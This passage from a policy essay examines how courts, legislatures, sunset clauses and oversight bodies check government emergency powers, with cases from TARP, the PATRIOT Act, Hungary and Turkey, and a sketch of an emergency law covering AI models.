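A right to sue is useful only if someone is able and willing to use it. A developer that the government orders to withdraw a model would have standing in a US court, and so would a customer with a clear loss, but a citizen who thought the order dangerous would not. The developer may prefer to negotiate. Anthropic did so in June 2026, and only a customer, Legion, sued. Some other countries allow a wider range of challengers. Fifty members of Spain's lower house can challenge a law or emergency decree directly, which is how Vox brought its case. Canadian judges let civil liberties groups sue in the public interest.

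Interim relief is an order that suspends a measure while the case continues. An American judge can grant it within days if the plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and if the public interest allows it. Higher courts can then suspend the judge's order. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but importers kept paying them for almost nine more months because the rulings were on hold during the appeals. Since June 2025, federal judges have generally been unable to block a policy for people who are not part of the case, though a class action can cover a large group. One developer might therefore win its model back while the same restriction still applied to its competitors.

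A court's final judgment may come too late to change what an emergency measure did. Each interval below starts when the measure began or the person was detained, and ends with the top court's ruling, except in Canada's case, where it ends with the first ruling.

| Measure | Time to ruling | Was it still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| New York worship limits | 7 weeks | Yes, but the state had just relaxed them for the plaintiffs |
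| US workplace vaccine rule | 10 weeks | Yes, for three days |
| German emergency brake | 7 months | No |
| US eviction ban | 12 months | Yes, in its reissued form |
| IEEPA tariffs | 12 months | Yes |
| Spanish lockdown | 16 months | No |
| Canadian emergency | 23 months | No |
| Hamdi's detention | About 2.5 years | Yes |
| Korematsu's exclusion | 2.6 years | The government had announced its end the day before |
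| Boumediene's detention | 6.4 years | Yes |

American courts were fastest when they acted on emergency applications, which they decide with little argument and sometimes little explanation. The steel companies got a full Supreme Court judgment in 55 days, but that was exceptional. The order that took Anthropic's models offline lasted 18 days, which is shorter than any interval in the table. At the tenfold speed assumed earlier, AI would make about 16 months' worth of progress even in the seven weeks of the New York case.

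A late ruling can still be useful. It can lead to refunds, although the Supreme Court left that question open for the tariffs, and it clarifies the limits on the next government. It can also do lasting damage if it upholds the emergency measure. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in Korematsu, warned that a military order ends with the emergency, but a principle that judges approve "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official who claims an urgent need.

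Congress can shorten the wait by specifying in the law which court hears challenges. Its 2024 statute on TikTok sent all challenges straight to one appeals court and delayed the ban for 270 days. The Supreme Court heard TikTok's case before the ban was due to start, and upheld the law with two days left. The government could rarely wait 270 days in an AI emergency. A statute could instead let an order take effect at once, require the government to give a judge its evidence in secret within 48 hours, and end the order after a week unless the judge agreed to extend it.

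## Emergency legislation, sunset clauses and oversight bodies

Congress could write such deadlines into law before a crisis, but legislatures often wait until one has begun. By then members have only days to decide, and the executive has usually written the first draft of the bill.

### The three-page bill of 2008

On 20 September 2008, five days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson proposed a three-page bill. It would have given him two years to spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets on whatever terms he chose. Under the bill, his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2009), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, describes the bill's path through Congress.

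House leaders reached a compromise after eight days of negotiation. The House debated it for three hours on 29 September and rejected it by 205 to 228. The Dow Jones share index fell 7 percent that day. The Senate then attached the rescue to a bill on insurance for mental illness, which the House had already passed, and added tax relief and higher deposit insurance. It approved the package on 1 October by 74 to 25. The House passed it two days later by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it at once, 13 days after Paulson's draft appeared. The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

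| | Paulson's draft | The law |
|---|---|---|
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Those, and any other financial instrument if needed for market stability |
| Release of the money | $700bn at once | $250bn, then $100bn if the president certified a need, then $350bn unless Congress passed a resolution against it |
| Court review | None | Limited, with orders to stop the Treasury mostly confined to constitutional violations |
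| Reports to Congress | After three months, then twice a year | Every 30 days, and after each $50bn of purchases |
| Independent overseers | None | A special inspector general, a congressional panel and the GAO |

The instalments were a weaker check than they appear, because the president could veto a resolution withholding the last $350 billion. They did force a debate in January 2009, when the Senate rejected such a resolution.

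Congress had also widened the power while adding supervision. By the end of November the Treasury had bought about $150 billion of shares in more than 50 institutions and none of the mortgage assets the programme was named after. The change probably helped, since buying shares strengthened banks faster than buying securities that nobody could price. But in December the Senate blocked a separate rescue of the car industry, and eight days later Bush relied on one broad phrase in the law to announce loans to General Motors and Chrysler from the same fund.

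### What the overseers could demand

The special inspector general had the strongest powers. The office could subpoena records from companies, and its agents could conduct searches and make arrests. By the end of 2023, its investigations had led to the recovery of more than $11.4 billion and the prosecution of 476 defendants, 328 of whom went to prison, according to SIGTARP's *Letter from the Special Inspector General*. These are the office's own figures, and other agencies worked on many of the cases.

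Party leaders in both chambers appointed the five members of the Congressional Oversight Panel. The panel could hold hearings and request data from federal agencies but could not issue subpoenas. It still found that in ten transactions the Treasury had paid $62.5 billion more than the assets were worth, as the television station 6abc reported. Some of the overpayment was a deliberate subsidy, because the Treasury had offered healthy banks uniform terms partly so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak.

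The government eventually recovered most of the money. The Congressional Budget Office cut its estimate of the programme's cost from $356 billion in 2009 to $25 billion, according to The Journalist's Resource. But the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) had also looked for harm that the accounts did not show, and it concluded in its final findings that the rescue had encouraged very large banks to take risks at taxpayers' expense and had left small banks paying more to borrow.

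The GAO had a right to see the programme's records, audited its accounts every year and reported at least every 60 days. In December 2008 it found that the Treasury had no adequate way to check whether banks were using the money as intended.

None of these bodies could stop a purchase, but they could embarrass officials, inform the next vote and, in the inspector general's case, help to send people to prison. The Treasury's authority to make new commitments expired in October 2010 and the panel's work ended the following April, according to Treasury official Massad's (2011) *Written Testimony Before the Congressional Oversight Panel*. Fraud cases take years, so investigators need to outlast the programme they investigate. The inspector general expected to close only in March 2024, according to SIGTARP.

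### Overseeing pandemic money

The CARES Act of March 2020 committed about $2.2 trillion and copied much of this design. It created another special inspector general, a five-member congressional commission and the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of existing inspectors general.

The copies worked less well. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader had to choose the commission's chair together but never did. The special inspector general ended up responsible for only two loan programmes, worth about $20 billion. That office expired on 27 March 2025 with about 40 cases open, Government Executive (2025) reports. The office referred some of them to other agencies and closed the rest.

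The committee of inspectors general did better, mainly because it could compare data across programmes. According to MeriTalk, its analytics centre had supported 951 investigations involving nearly 23,000 subjects by September 2024. The centre was due to close a year later, but Congress extended the committee's term to 2034.

Stolen pandemic aid was much harder to recover than money stolen after 2008. By April 2024 the Justice Department's task force had charged more than 3,500 people but seized or recovered through forfeiture only $1.4 billion, The Washington Times (2024) reported. That is little more than 1 percent of the $100 billion to $135 billion that the GAO estimates was lost to fraud in unemployment benefits alone. TARP had paid institutions that investigators could still find and sue years later, whereas pandemic programmes paid millions of people, often on their word that they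 qualified. When money or access goes out that quickly, checks beforehand are far more effective than audits afterwards.

### Firing the auditors

Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and the president can remove them. On 30 March 2020 the inspectors general chose Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general at the Pentagon, to lead the pandemic committee. Eight days later Trump replaced Fine at the Pentagon, which disqualified him from leading the committee. Trump removed or replaced four other permanent or acting inspectors general that spring.

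The law already required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. For two earlier removals, Trump had given little more reason than a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring detailed reasons specific to each case. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the notice or the detailed reasons. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could then have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

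A notice rule delays a determined president by at most 30 days. The GAO is better protected because it belongs to the legislative branch, and only Congress can remove its head. The GAO can audit an emergency programme, but Congress could not give it the power to halt one, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law.

### The USA PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

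An auditor's report matters more if legislators soon have to vote on the power it describes. A sunset clause sets the date for that vote and requires the power's defenders to assemble a majority to keep it, rather than leaving its critics to assemble one to repeal it.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Of the other two, one let investigators keep wiretapping a suspect who changed phones, and the other let them obtain business records. Congress kept renewing these two, along with a 2004 provision on suspects with no known link to a foreign group. Three of the extensions lasted a year or less.

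In May 2011 Congress renewed the Patriot Act's expiring surveillance provisions for four more years. Many members did not know that the government was using one of them, the business-records provision in section 215, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned of a secret interpretation of the law but could not reveal what it was.

The sunset clause on these Patriot Act provisions produced no reform in 2011, when the members voting lacked the facts about the government's bulk collection of phone records. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 changed the next vote. The provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015 because the Senate could not agree, and a day later Congress renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection. Supporters of the programme accepted the change partly because they would otherwise have lost the powers altogether.

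The provisions lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewals, Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill in May. A savings clause still let the FBI use the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse and for offences committed before it.

### Britain's six-monthly votes

Ministers published Britain's Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The House of Commons completed every stage of the bill in one day, without a recorded vote. Most of the act was to expire after two years. Ministers had to report every two months, and every six months the Commons voted on whether the temporary provisions should continue.

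The government won the vote by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 it won without a recorded vote. The main temporary provisions expired in March 2022, although ministers had ended some earlier and extended a few others.

In those votes, members had to keep or reject all the remaining temporary provisions together, and few wanted to end measures such as the emergency registration of nurses. One provision let police detain people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under it and found that all of them were wrong, but the Commons could not remove it separately. Ministers imposed the lockdowns under a different law, a 1984 public health act, which let them make rules first and seek approval up to 28 days later, not counting parliamentary recesses.

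The votes did give members some leverage. Before the September 2020 vote, rebels in the governing party obtained a promise that the Commons would vote on major national restrictions in advance where possible. The Commons voted on the second English lockdown the day before it began.

### Chadha and the border wall

As originally enacted in 1976, the National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, according to LegBranch. Such a resolution needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not require the president's signature.

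In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court removed Congress's option to overrule executive decisions by a resolution that never goes to the president. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the United States, and the House overruled that decision by a resolution it passed alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

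In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that a determined majority would reach the same impasse with the president either way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). That was true only because *Chadha* had already made the concurrent resolution unenforceable. Under the original design, a majority in each chamber could have ended an emergency without the president's agreement.

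The difference decided the dispute over Trump's border wall in 2019. Both chambers voted twice to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

| | First resolution | Second resolution |
|---|---|---|
| House vote to end the emergency | 245–182 | 236–174 |
| Senate vote to end the emergency | 59–41 | 54–41 |
| Veto | 15 March 2019 | 15 October 2019 |
| Override vote | House, 248–181 | Senate, 53–36 |
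| Needed, at two thirds of those voting | 286 | 60 |
| Shortfall | 38 | 7 |

AP (2019) noted that the first override vote ran mostly along party lines. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators, about 6 percent of Congress, or 146 representatives.

A concurrent resolution can still express disapproval. In June 2026 Congress used one to direct Trump to withdraw forces from the war with Iran. The Senate adopted it by 50 to 48, and the White House said it had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). The resolution did not have the force of law (McDaniel, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026).

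Leaders can also prevent a vote. The act sets deadlines meant to bring a resolution to the floor within weeks, but each chamber may change its own rules, and House majorities of both parties have suspended the deadlines. Democrats did so in 2021 to protect the COVID-19 emergency, and Republicans did so later to protect Trump's tariffs. When the Republican suspension expired in February 2026, three members of the party refused to extend it. The House then voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, according to *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CFR expected a veto and saw almost no chance of an override. Nine days after the vote, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs.

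The Congressional Research Service found that, by February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end national emergencies, one of which became law. President Biden signed that resolution, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end it.

### Making approval the default

Under the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, a national emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution. Congress would therefore have to act to continue an emergency rather than to end one. It would have to approve both the declaration and the individual powers, and renew that approval every year. If Congress refused, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. The bill limits debate in the Senate so that a minority could not block approval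 by filibuster. If an attack or other emergency prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next convened.

The reform would give Congress more power than it lost in *Chadha*. The 1976 act required both chambers to vote to end an emergency, but under the bill either chamber could end one by not voting to approve it. Had the bill been in force in 2019 and representatives voted the same way, the border emergency would have lapsed on 17 March, because only 182 of them opposed ending it. Leaders could still suspend the fast-track rules to block a vote, but that would end the emergency instead of prolonging it.

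A coalition letter published by POGO argues that the president could still act quickly under the 30-day limit. JURIST's *The Art of Nonviolent Reform* (2025) overstates the case by arguing that the limit carries no risk, because Congress would surely approve a response to a true emergency. In 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue while markets were collapsing, and it might have done so again. Members could also demand unrelated concessions for their votes. If the president's party controlled both chambers, approval might be automatic and would make a weak emergency look more legitimate.

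The bill would require the government to terminate contracts made under its emergency powers when an emergency ended, so a company asked to build secure data centres might refuse to start work before day 30. The bill also exempts emergencies that use only IEEPA, including most of those now in force. A president could still declare an emergency against a foreign AI developer under that law and renew it every year without a vote.

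A Senate committee approved an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE Act by 12 to 2 in 2019, and a House committee approved another in September 2024. Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the bill on 20 August 2026 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

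### What the states changed after COVID-19

Several states have adopted limits like these. In a ruling similar to *Chadha*, Pennsylvania's supreme court held in July 2020 that legislators could not end the governor's COVID-19 emergency without sending him the resolution to sign or veto. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and legislators can end one sooner by simple majority. Legislators ended the COVID-19 emergency within a month of the vote. Ohio's legislators overrode a veto in 2021 to give themselves the power to cancel an emergency after 30 days.

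In 2021, Kentucky's legislature had to decide whether to extend an emergency that was still needed. A law passed that year limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days. When infections surged in September, Governor Andy Beshear called a special session. In three days, legislators extended the emergency to January and abolished the statewide mask rule for schools. The state kept an emergency response, but a weaker one than Beshear wanted. Local health officials had warned that such limits would hamper future responses. The extension also depended on Beshear's cooperation, because at the time only the governor could call the legislature back.

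### Drafting an emergency law on AI

A legislature writing emergency powers over AI would have to settle the same details. The terms below are one possible set, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 14 days for orders that shut down a model or take over a facility, a year for powers to demand information | Drastic powers need earlier review |
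| Renewal | 60 days at a time, by majority vote in both chambers, with a separate vote on each power | Britain's single vote protected powers that nobody could defend |
| Reports | Within 48 hours of each order, and at least three days before a renewal vote | Members who renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2011 lacked basic facts |
| Audit | The GAO, plus a panel appointed by both parties with subpoena power | The president cannot dismiss either |
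| After expiry | Auditors continue for five years, and officials return or delete data and model copies | Cases outlast powers, and a savings clause can preserve a power after its end date |

At the tenfold speed assumed earlier, even 14 days is a long time. But if members had to vote every two days, they would have no time to read the evidence and might approve everything. Reports triggered by events can keep members informed between votes. The 2008 law required a report after every $50 billion of purchases, and an AI law could require one whenever officials restricted another model or learned that a restricted model was more capable than they had thought.

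Letting a simple majority renew emergency powers makes renewal possible in a real crisis but offers little protection when one party controls the government. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority for each successive renewal. A milder option is to require some opposition votes only for renewing the powers most open to abuse, such as the power to take over a company.

The auditors would need the data-access rights discussed earlier, along with specialists with security clearances who can test models themselves. The Commerce Department's testing centre could supply evidence, but it should not be the only auditor of its own department's orders. The panel should also have a way of choosing its chair that cannot deadlock, such as alternating between the parties every six months.

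## Telling crisis response from a seizure of power: Hungary, Turkey and COVID-19

An oversight panel also has to recognise abuse, and checking whether officials followed the law is not enough. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, a study of 853 emergency declarations, classes only 115 as unlawful. But a government can follow its constitution and still use emergency powers to weaken its opponents.

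Six signs help distinguish a crisis response from an attempt to hold on to power, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Measures unrelated to the threat | Whether the measure would still make sense if the government had no rivals | Officials are using a fast procedure for ordinary business |
| No end date | Who decides when the powers end | Nobody can tell yet how long the crisis will last |
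| Penalties for speech | Whether police use them against critics | False claims can do real harm, for example by promoting fake cures |
| Purges of judges or officials | Whether each person gets reasons and a hearing | Some officials may have joined a plot |
| Election rules changed under emergency rule | Whether the change helps the party in power | Voting may be unsafe for a time |
| Powers made permanent | Whether the legislature debated each power separately | The measure worked, as home telehealth did in the United States |

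### Hungary's law without an end date

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger", one of the country's constitutional forms of emergency, on 11 March 2020. Emergency decrees normally lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend them. On 30 March parliament, in which Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally held two thirds of the seats, agreed to the extensions in advance. The government could now override statutes by decree for as long as the state of danger lasted, and it decided when to end it.

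The same law suspended by-elections and referendums. It also set a penalty of up to five years in prison for spreading falsehoods or distorted facts that could hinder the response. In May police questioned at least two people over Facebook posts, though prosecutors charged neither.

Orbán's supporters replied that parliament was still sitting and could withdraw its consent at any time. In June parliament repealed the law, and the government ended the state of danger after 99 days. Justice Minister Judit Varga suggested that foreign critics should apologise. But the end of the state of danger was not enough reason for observers to relax. A companion law let the government declare a new kind of health emergency for six months at a time, on the advice of the chief medical officer and without parliament's approval, and the speech offence stayed in the criminal code.

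Other signs were visible by then. In April a decree had created a special economic zone around a Samsung battery plant in Göd, a town that the opposition had won the year before. The plant's local business tax now went to the county assembly, which Fidesz controlled, instead of to the town. The government said it was protecting jobs, but redirecting the tax did little to stop the virus. In June parliament gave the government a permanent power to create such zones.

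In December 2020, during a second state of danger, Hungary's parliament changed the election law. To run a national list, a party now needed candidates in 71 constituencies instead of 27. The government said this would stop sham parties from collecting campaign money, which had been a real problem. The new rule also pushed a divided opposition towards a single list. Protest was illegal at the time because of a ban on gatherings.

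### Cash machines and the war in Ukraine

In May 2022 Hungary's parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger, and the government declared one because of the war in Ukraine. A separate emergency over mass immigration had applied across the country since March 2016 and was due to run until September 2026.

The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) lists decrees under the Ukraine emergency that appear unrelated to it. One banned banks from removing cash machines, and others changed a tax on banks and the rules on bankruptcy. In September 2025 the government gave the justice minister full access to the files of an investigation into alleged crimes at a youth detention centre. A decree of February 2026 ordered courts to drop pending cases about a levy on local councils. The cash machine ban may have been popular and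 harmless, but the February decree protected the government from lawsuits it might have lost.

Hungary's Constitutional Court did little to stop this. In 2025 it considered 24 cases on emergency measures and decided none on the substance. It rejected nine on formal grounds and closed 15 because the government had since repealed the rule. Parliament also turned most of the emergency measures into ordinary statutes. One 2025 act, according to its title, raises decrees issued over the war to the level of an act of parliament.

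The government did need parliament's permission to extend the state of danger. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, argued in February 2026 that this requirement did not limit the government in practice, because the governing parties held a stable two-thirds majority (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026).

### What the 2026 election changed

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 and conceded. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, with the highest turnout since 1990. Emergency rule had not made Orbán impossible to remove, which is evidence against describing Hungary as a full dictatorship. But a narrower victory would have left much of his system in place, because changing many important laws required the votes of two thirds of the members present.

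On 6 May, between the election and the change of government, the Constitutional Court annulled the parts of the February decree that interfered with court cases. The new government let the state of danger expire on 13 May. In June parliament voted 135 to 44 to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, as Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports. Orbán's government had set up the office to investigate foreign political influence. An adviser to the EU's top court thought the threat of investigation could lead journalists to censor themselves.

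The new majority then took several steps that would look alarming judged by the list of signs. It limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which rules out Orbán's return to the post, according to Heute's *Ungarn stoppt mögliches Orbán-Comeback* (2026). A constitutional amendment of 13 July ended President Tamás Sulyok's term and restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them on 1 September. Fidesz boycotted parliament, and Orbán said that Hungarian democracy was over, Pester Lloyd's *Der Rückbau des Orbán-Systems* (2026) reports. Sulyok signed the amendment anyway, according to ABC News' *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026).

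An observer should apply the signs to Magyar's government as strictly as to Orbán's. Magyar was not governing under a state of danger when he made these changes, and some of them limit his own majority. The July amendment restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction, let it choose its own president and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. But parliament also extended its use of shortened procedures to the end of the year. If Tisza replaces the departing judges with loyalists, the change will resemble the one it was meant to undo.

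The legal adviser Gábor Spuller, whose argument Wahl summarises, warns the EU against releasing frozen funds merely because violations have stopped, and wants evidence that independent institutions are being rebuilt. EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reports that the EU's procedure over the risk of a serious breach of its values was still open in November.

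### Turkey after the coup attempt

Turkey's emergency began with a much more violent threat. On the night of 15 July 2016, soldiers bombed parliament and tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and about 250 people died resisting them. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who had spent years placing supporters in the police, courts and army. The government was plainly justified in removing some officials.

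The speed and breadth of the purge are harder to explain as crisis response. Within a day of the coup attempt, before the state of emergency had begun, the authorities suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total. Nobody could have investigated that many people overnight, so officials must have had names ready. Over the next two years the government issued more than 30 emergency decrees, many of which listed large numbers of people to dismiss without giving individual reasons. About 400 of those people were academics who in January 2016, six months before the coup attempt, had signed a petition against military operations in Kurdish areas.

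Official figures for measures taken directly by decree are as follows.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Dismissals from public service | 125,678 |
| Closures of organisations, including schools, associations and media outlets | 2,761 |
| Retired officers and police stripped of their rank | 3,213 |
| Students abroad who lost their scholarships | 270 |

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney write in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that more than 140,000 people were dismissed. Their count probably includes dismissals by other routes. They also write that the government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup.

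A Turkish decree of February 2017 showed two of the signs. It contained rules on winter tyres, which had nothing to do with the coup. Two months before a constitutional referendum, it also removed the election board's power to punish private broadcasters for one-sided campaign coverage. The Constitutional Court had ruled in October 2016 that it could not review emergency decrees, reversing its position from the early 1990s.

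On 16 April 2017, 51.4 percent of Turkish voters approved replacing the parliamentary system with a presidential one. Johnson notes that the change gave the president, among other powers, sole authority to declare a state of emergency. Governors could ban rallies under emergency rule, and many journalists who might have questioned the plan were in prison. The margin was small enough that these restrictions could have decided the result, though nobody can prove that they did.

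The emergency expired in July 2018, after Erdoğan won the first election under the new system. Within a week, parliament passed a law that kept some of the powers. For three years, ministries could keep dismissing officials for alleged links to terrorism, and police could hold some suspects for up to 12 days without charge. Parliament extended these provisions in 2021. Another part of the law, which has no end date, lets governors bar people from entering or leaving an area for up to 15 days.

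### An appeals commission chosen by the government

In January 2017, under pressure from the Council of Europe, the Turkish government created a commission to review the dismissals and closures. The European Court of Human Rights then told dismissed officials to apply to the commission before bringing a case to the court, which kept tens of thousands of cases out of the court.

The government chose five of the commission's seven members. It held no hearings, and many applicants had to contest their dismissal without knowing the evidence against them. The commission issued its first decisions in December 2017, 17 months after the first dismissals, and finished only in January 2023. By then it had accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, or 14 percent.

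Even that low rate means that, by its own commission's standards, the government had wrongly dismissed thousands of people. Most had spent years without a public salary, and the decrees had cancelled many of their passports. An appeals body can make a purge look reviewable while delaying real review. A better body would have members the executive did not choose, a duty to disclose evidence and a deadline of months.

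### Scoring 144 governments in the pandemic

Hungary and Turkey are extreme cases. To learn how common the signs are, researchers at the University of Gothenburg's V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy, scored the pandemic measures of 144 countries (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021, *Pandemic backsliding*). They took their standards mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states suspend some rights in an emergency if the measures are necessary, proportionate and temporary.

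Coders looked for seven types of violation. They rated six from 0 to 3 and the seventh, the absence of a time limit, from 0 to 2, so the worst possible total was 20. The index is a country's total divided by 20. A lockdown counted as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. Postponing an election did not count as a violation.

| Violation, March to December 2020 | Countries | Example |
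|---|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 | Belarus detained a journalist whose article questioned official statistics |
| No time limit | 51 | Mexico and Russia |
| Official disinformation | 39 | Tanzania's president denied the virus was a problem |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 | Zambia adjourned its parliament indefinitely in July, and it resumed in September |
| Discrimination | 24 | Bulgaria's measures discriminated against Roma communities |
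| Breach of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 | El Salvador detained people for breaking rules it had not yet announced |
| Widespread violence by police or soldiers | 6 | Kenyan police killed at least 21 people while enforcing curfews |

The media figure probably overstates pandemic abuse, because coders could not always separate new restrictions from old ones and so took the general state of press freedom into account. The scores also put different problems on a single scale. Malawi scored 0.10 for most of the period only because some measures had no time limit, while a higher score could come from one severe category of abuse or several mild ones.

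*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) tracks the scores to June 2021. By then, 13 governments had committed no violations, 30 minor ones, 57 moderate ones and 44 major ones. The average score fell from 0.24 in spring 2020 to 0.18 a year later, which suggests that governments committed many of the early violations in haste and later corrected them.

Sri Lanka, one of the three worst violators, forced Muslim families to cremate their dead, against their religion and the World Health Organization's guidelines. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three court rulings against arbitrary detention, and in May 2021 his allies removed the judges responsible. Denmark and New Zealand kept to the standards, but a government did not have to be rich to largely comply. Bolivia, which V-Dem did not class as a democracy, also kept to them, and Moldova had only minor violations.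 Lesotho's violation score fell from 0.4 to 0.1 after its High Court ruled that the prime minister had closed parliament illegally.

Governments also held most elections on time. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that they postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date. Setting the new date immediately is a good way for a government to show that it is delaying an election in good faith.

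Governments often defended harsh measures as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues found no link between the index and reported COVID-19 deaths in 138 countries, after allowing for earlier deaths, age, health spending and the level of democracy. Countries that restricted the media did report fewer deaths, but the most likely reason is that their governments could hide them. A small benefit is still possible, since counts of excess deaths existed for only 63 of the countries. But the findings put the burden of proof on a government that claims it must silence critics to protect the public.

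### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That increase is relative. If, say, 2 in 100 democracies would otherwise begin to erode in a given year, 3.5 in 100 would under emergency rule, and most emergencies would still do no lasting damage.

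The estimate also depends on the data and method. An earlier version, which the two researchers summarised for Good Authority, put the increase at 59 percent. It used 54 episodes of decline and controlled for economic development and inequality. Of the declines that coincided with an emergency, 86 percent ended in the collapse of democracy.

Neither version proves that emergency powers cause the decline. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy have more reason to declare emergencies, so their intention could produce both the declaration and the decline. A crisis can also harm democracy directly by frightening voters into supporting a strongman.

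Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were linked to democratic decline, but found no such link for natural disasters. This is a partial test of whether emergency powers alone do the damage. Leaders don't control when an earthquake strikes, so their intentions matter less to whether there is an emergency. If the powers alone did the damage, disaster emergencies should also be linked to decline. But these emergencies are often short and confined to one region, which gives a leader less opportunity to exploit them. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that human rights suffered more after disasters where emergencies were easy to declare, which suggests that disaster emergencies are not always harmless.

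An AI emergency would usually be man-made, and often domestic. Peltz's evidence suggests that this type of emergency deserves more suspicion.

### Checks that had weakened beforehand

Defenders of emergency powers can reply that Hungary and Turkey are weak evidence about healthy democracies, because both governments had weakened the courts and the press before their emergencies. The history supports this argument. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries dates Hungary's rapid decline from 2010, when Orbán began to rewrite the constitution and bring judges under his control. Erdoğan had tightened his hold on Turkey's media and courts well before 2016.

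Research on other crises also partly supports the reply. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly through the growth of security agencies and through populist politics, and less through emergency powers. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of research on the pandemic, reports that some studies found the pandemic sped up an existing democratic decline in Hungary, India and El Salvador, while others found no such effect in the Czech Republic or Slovakia. One study in the review found that countries with a stronger rule of law had a lower risk of decline.

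Still, the emergency let Erdoğan do things he could not easily have done before. Turkish law normally required a disciplinary case against each official, and 125,000 such cases would have taken many years. The emergency mattered less in Hungary, where fewer checks remained. The government already had the votes to pass any statute it liked, so decrees mainly gave it speed and freedom from debate.

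South Korea is a harder case for the reply because it shows that weak checks can still work if enough people recognise the signs at once. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the erosion there from 2013, so the country's checks had also weakened when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. His first order banned political activity, and troops moved on parliament and the election commission. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, and some soldiers hesitated. Lawmakers voted the decree down within hours, and Yoon later lost office.

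The study included only countries that had become less democratic, so it cannot show how often emergencies lead to democratic decline. It does support looking at a country's condition before the crisis as well as its emergency measures. The V-Dem Institute's separate index of backsliding risk applies this idea by combining violations with whether democracy was already declining.

### Which signs count for most

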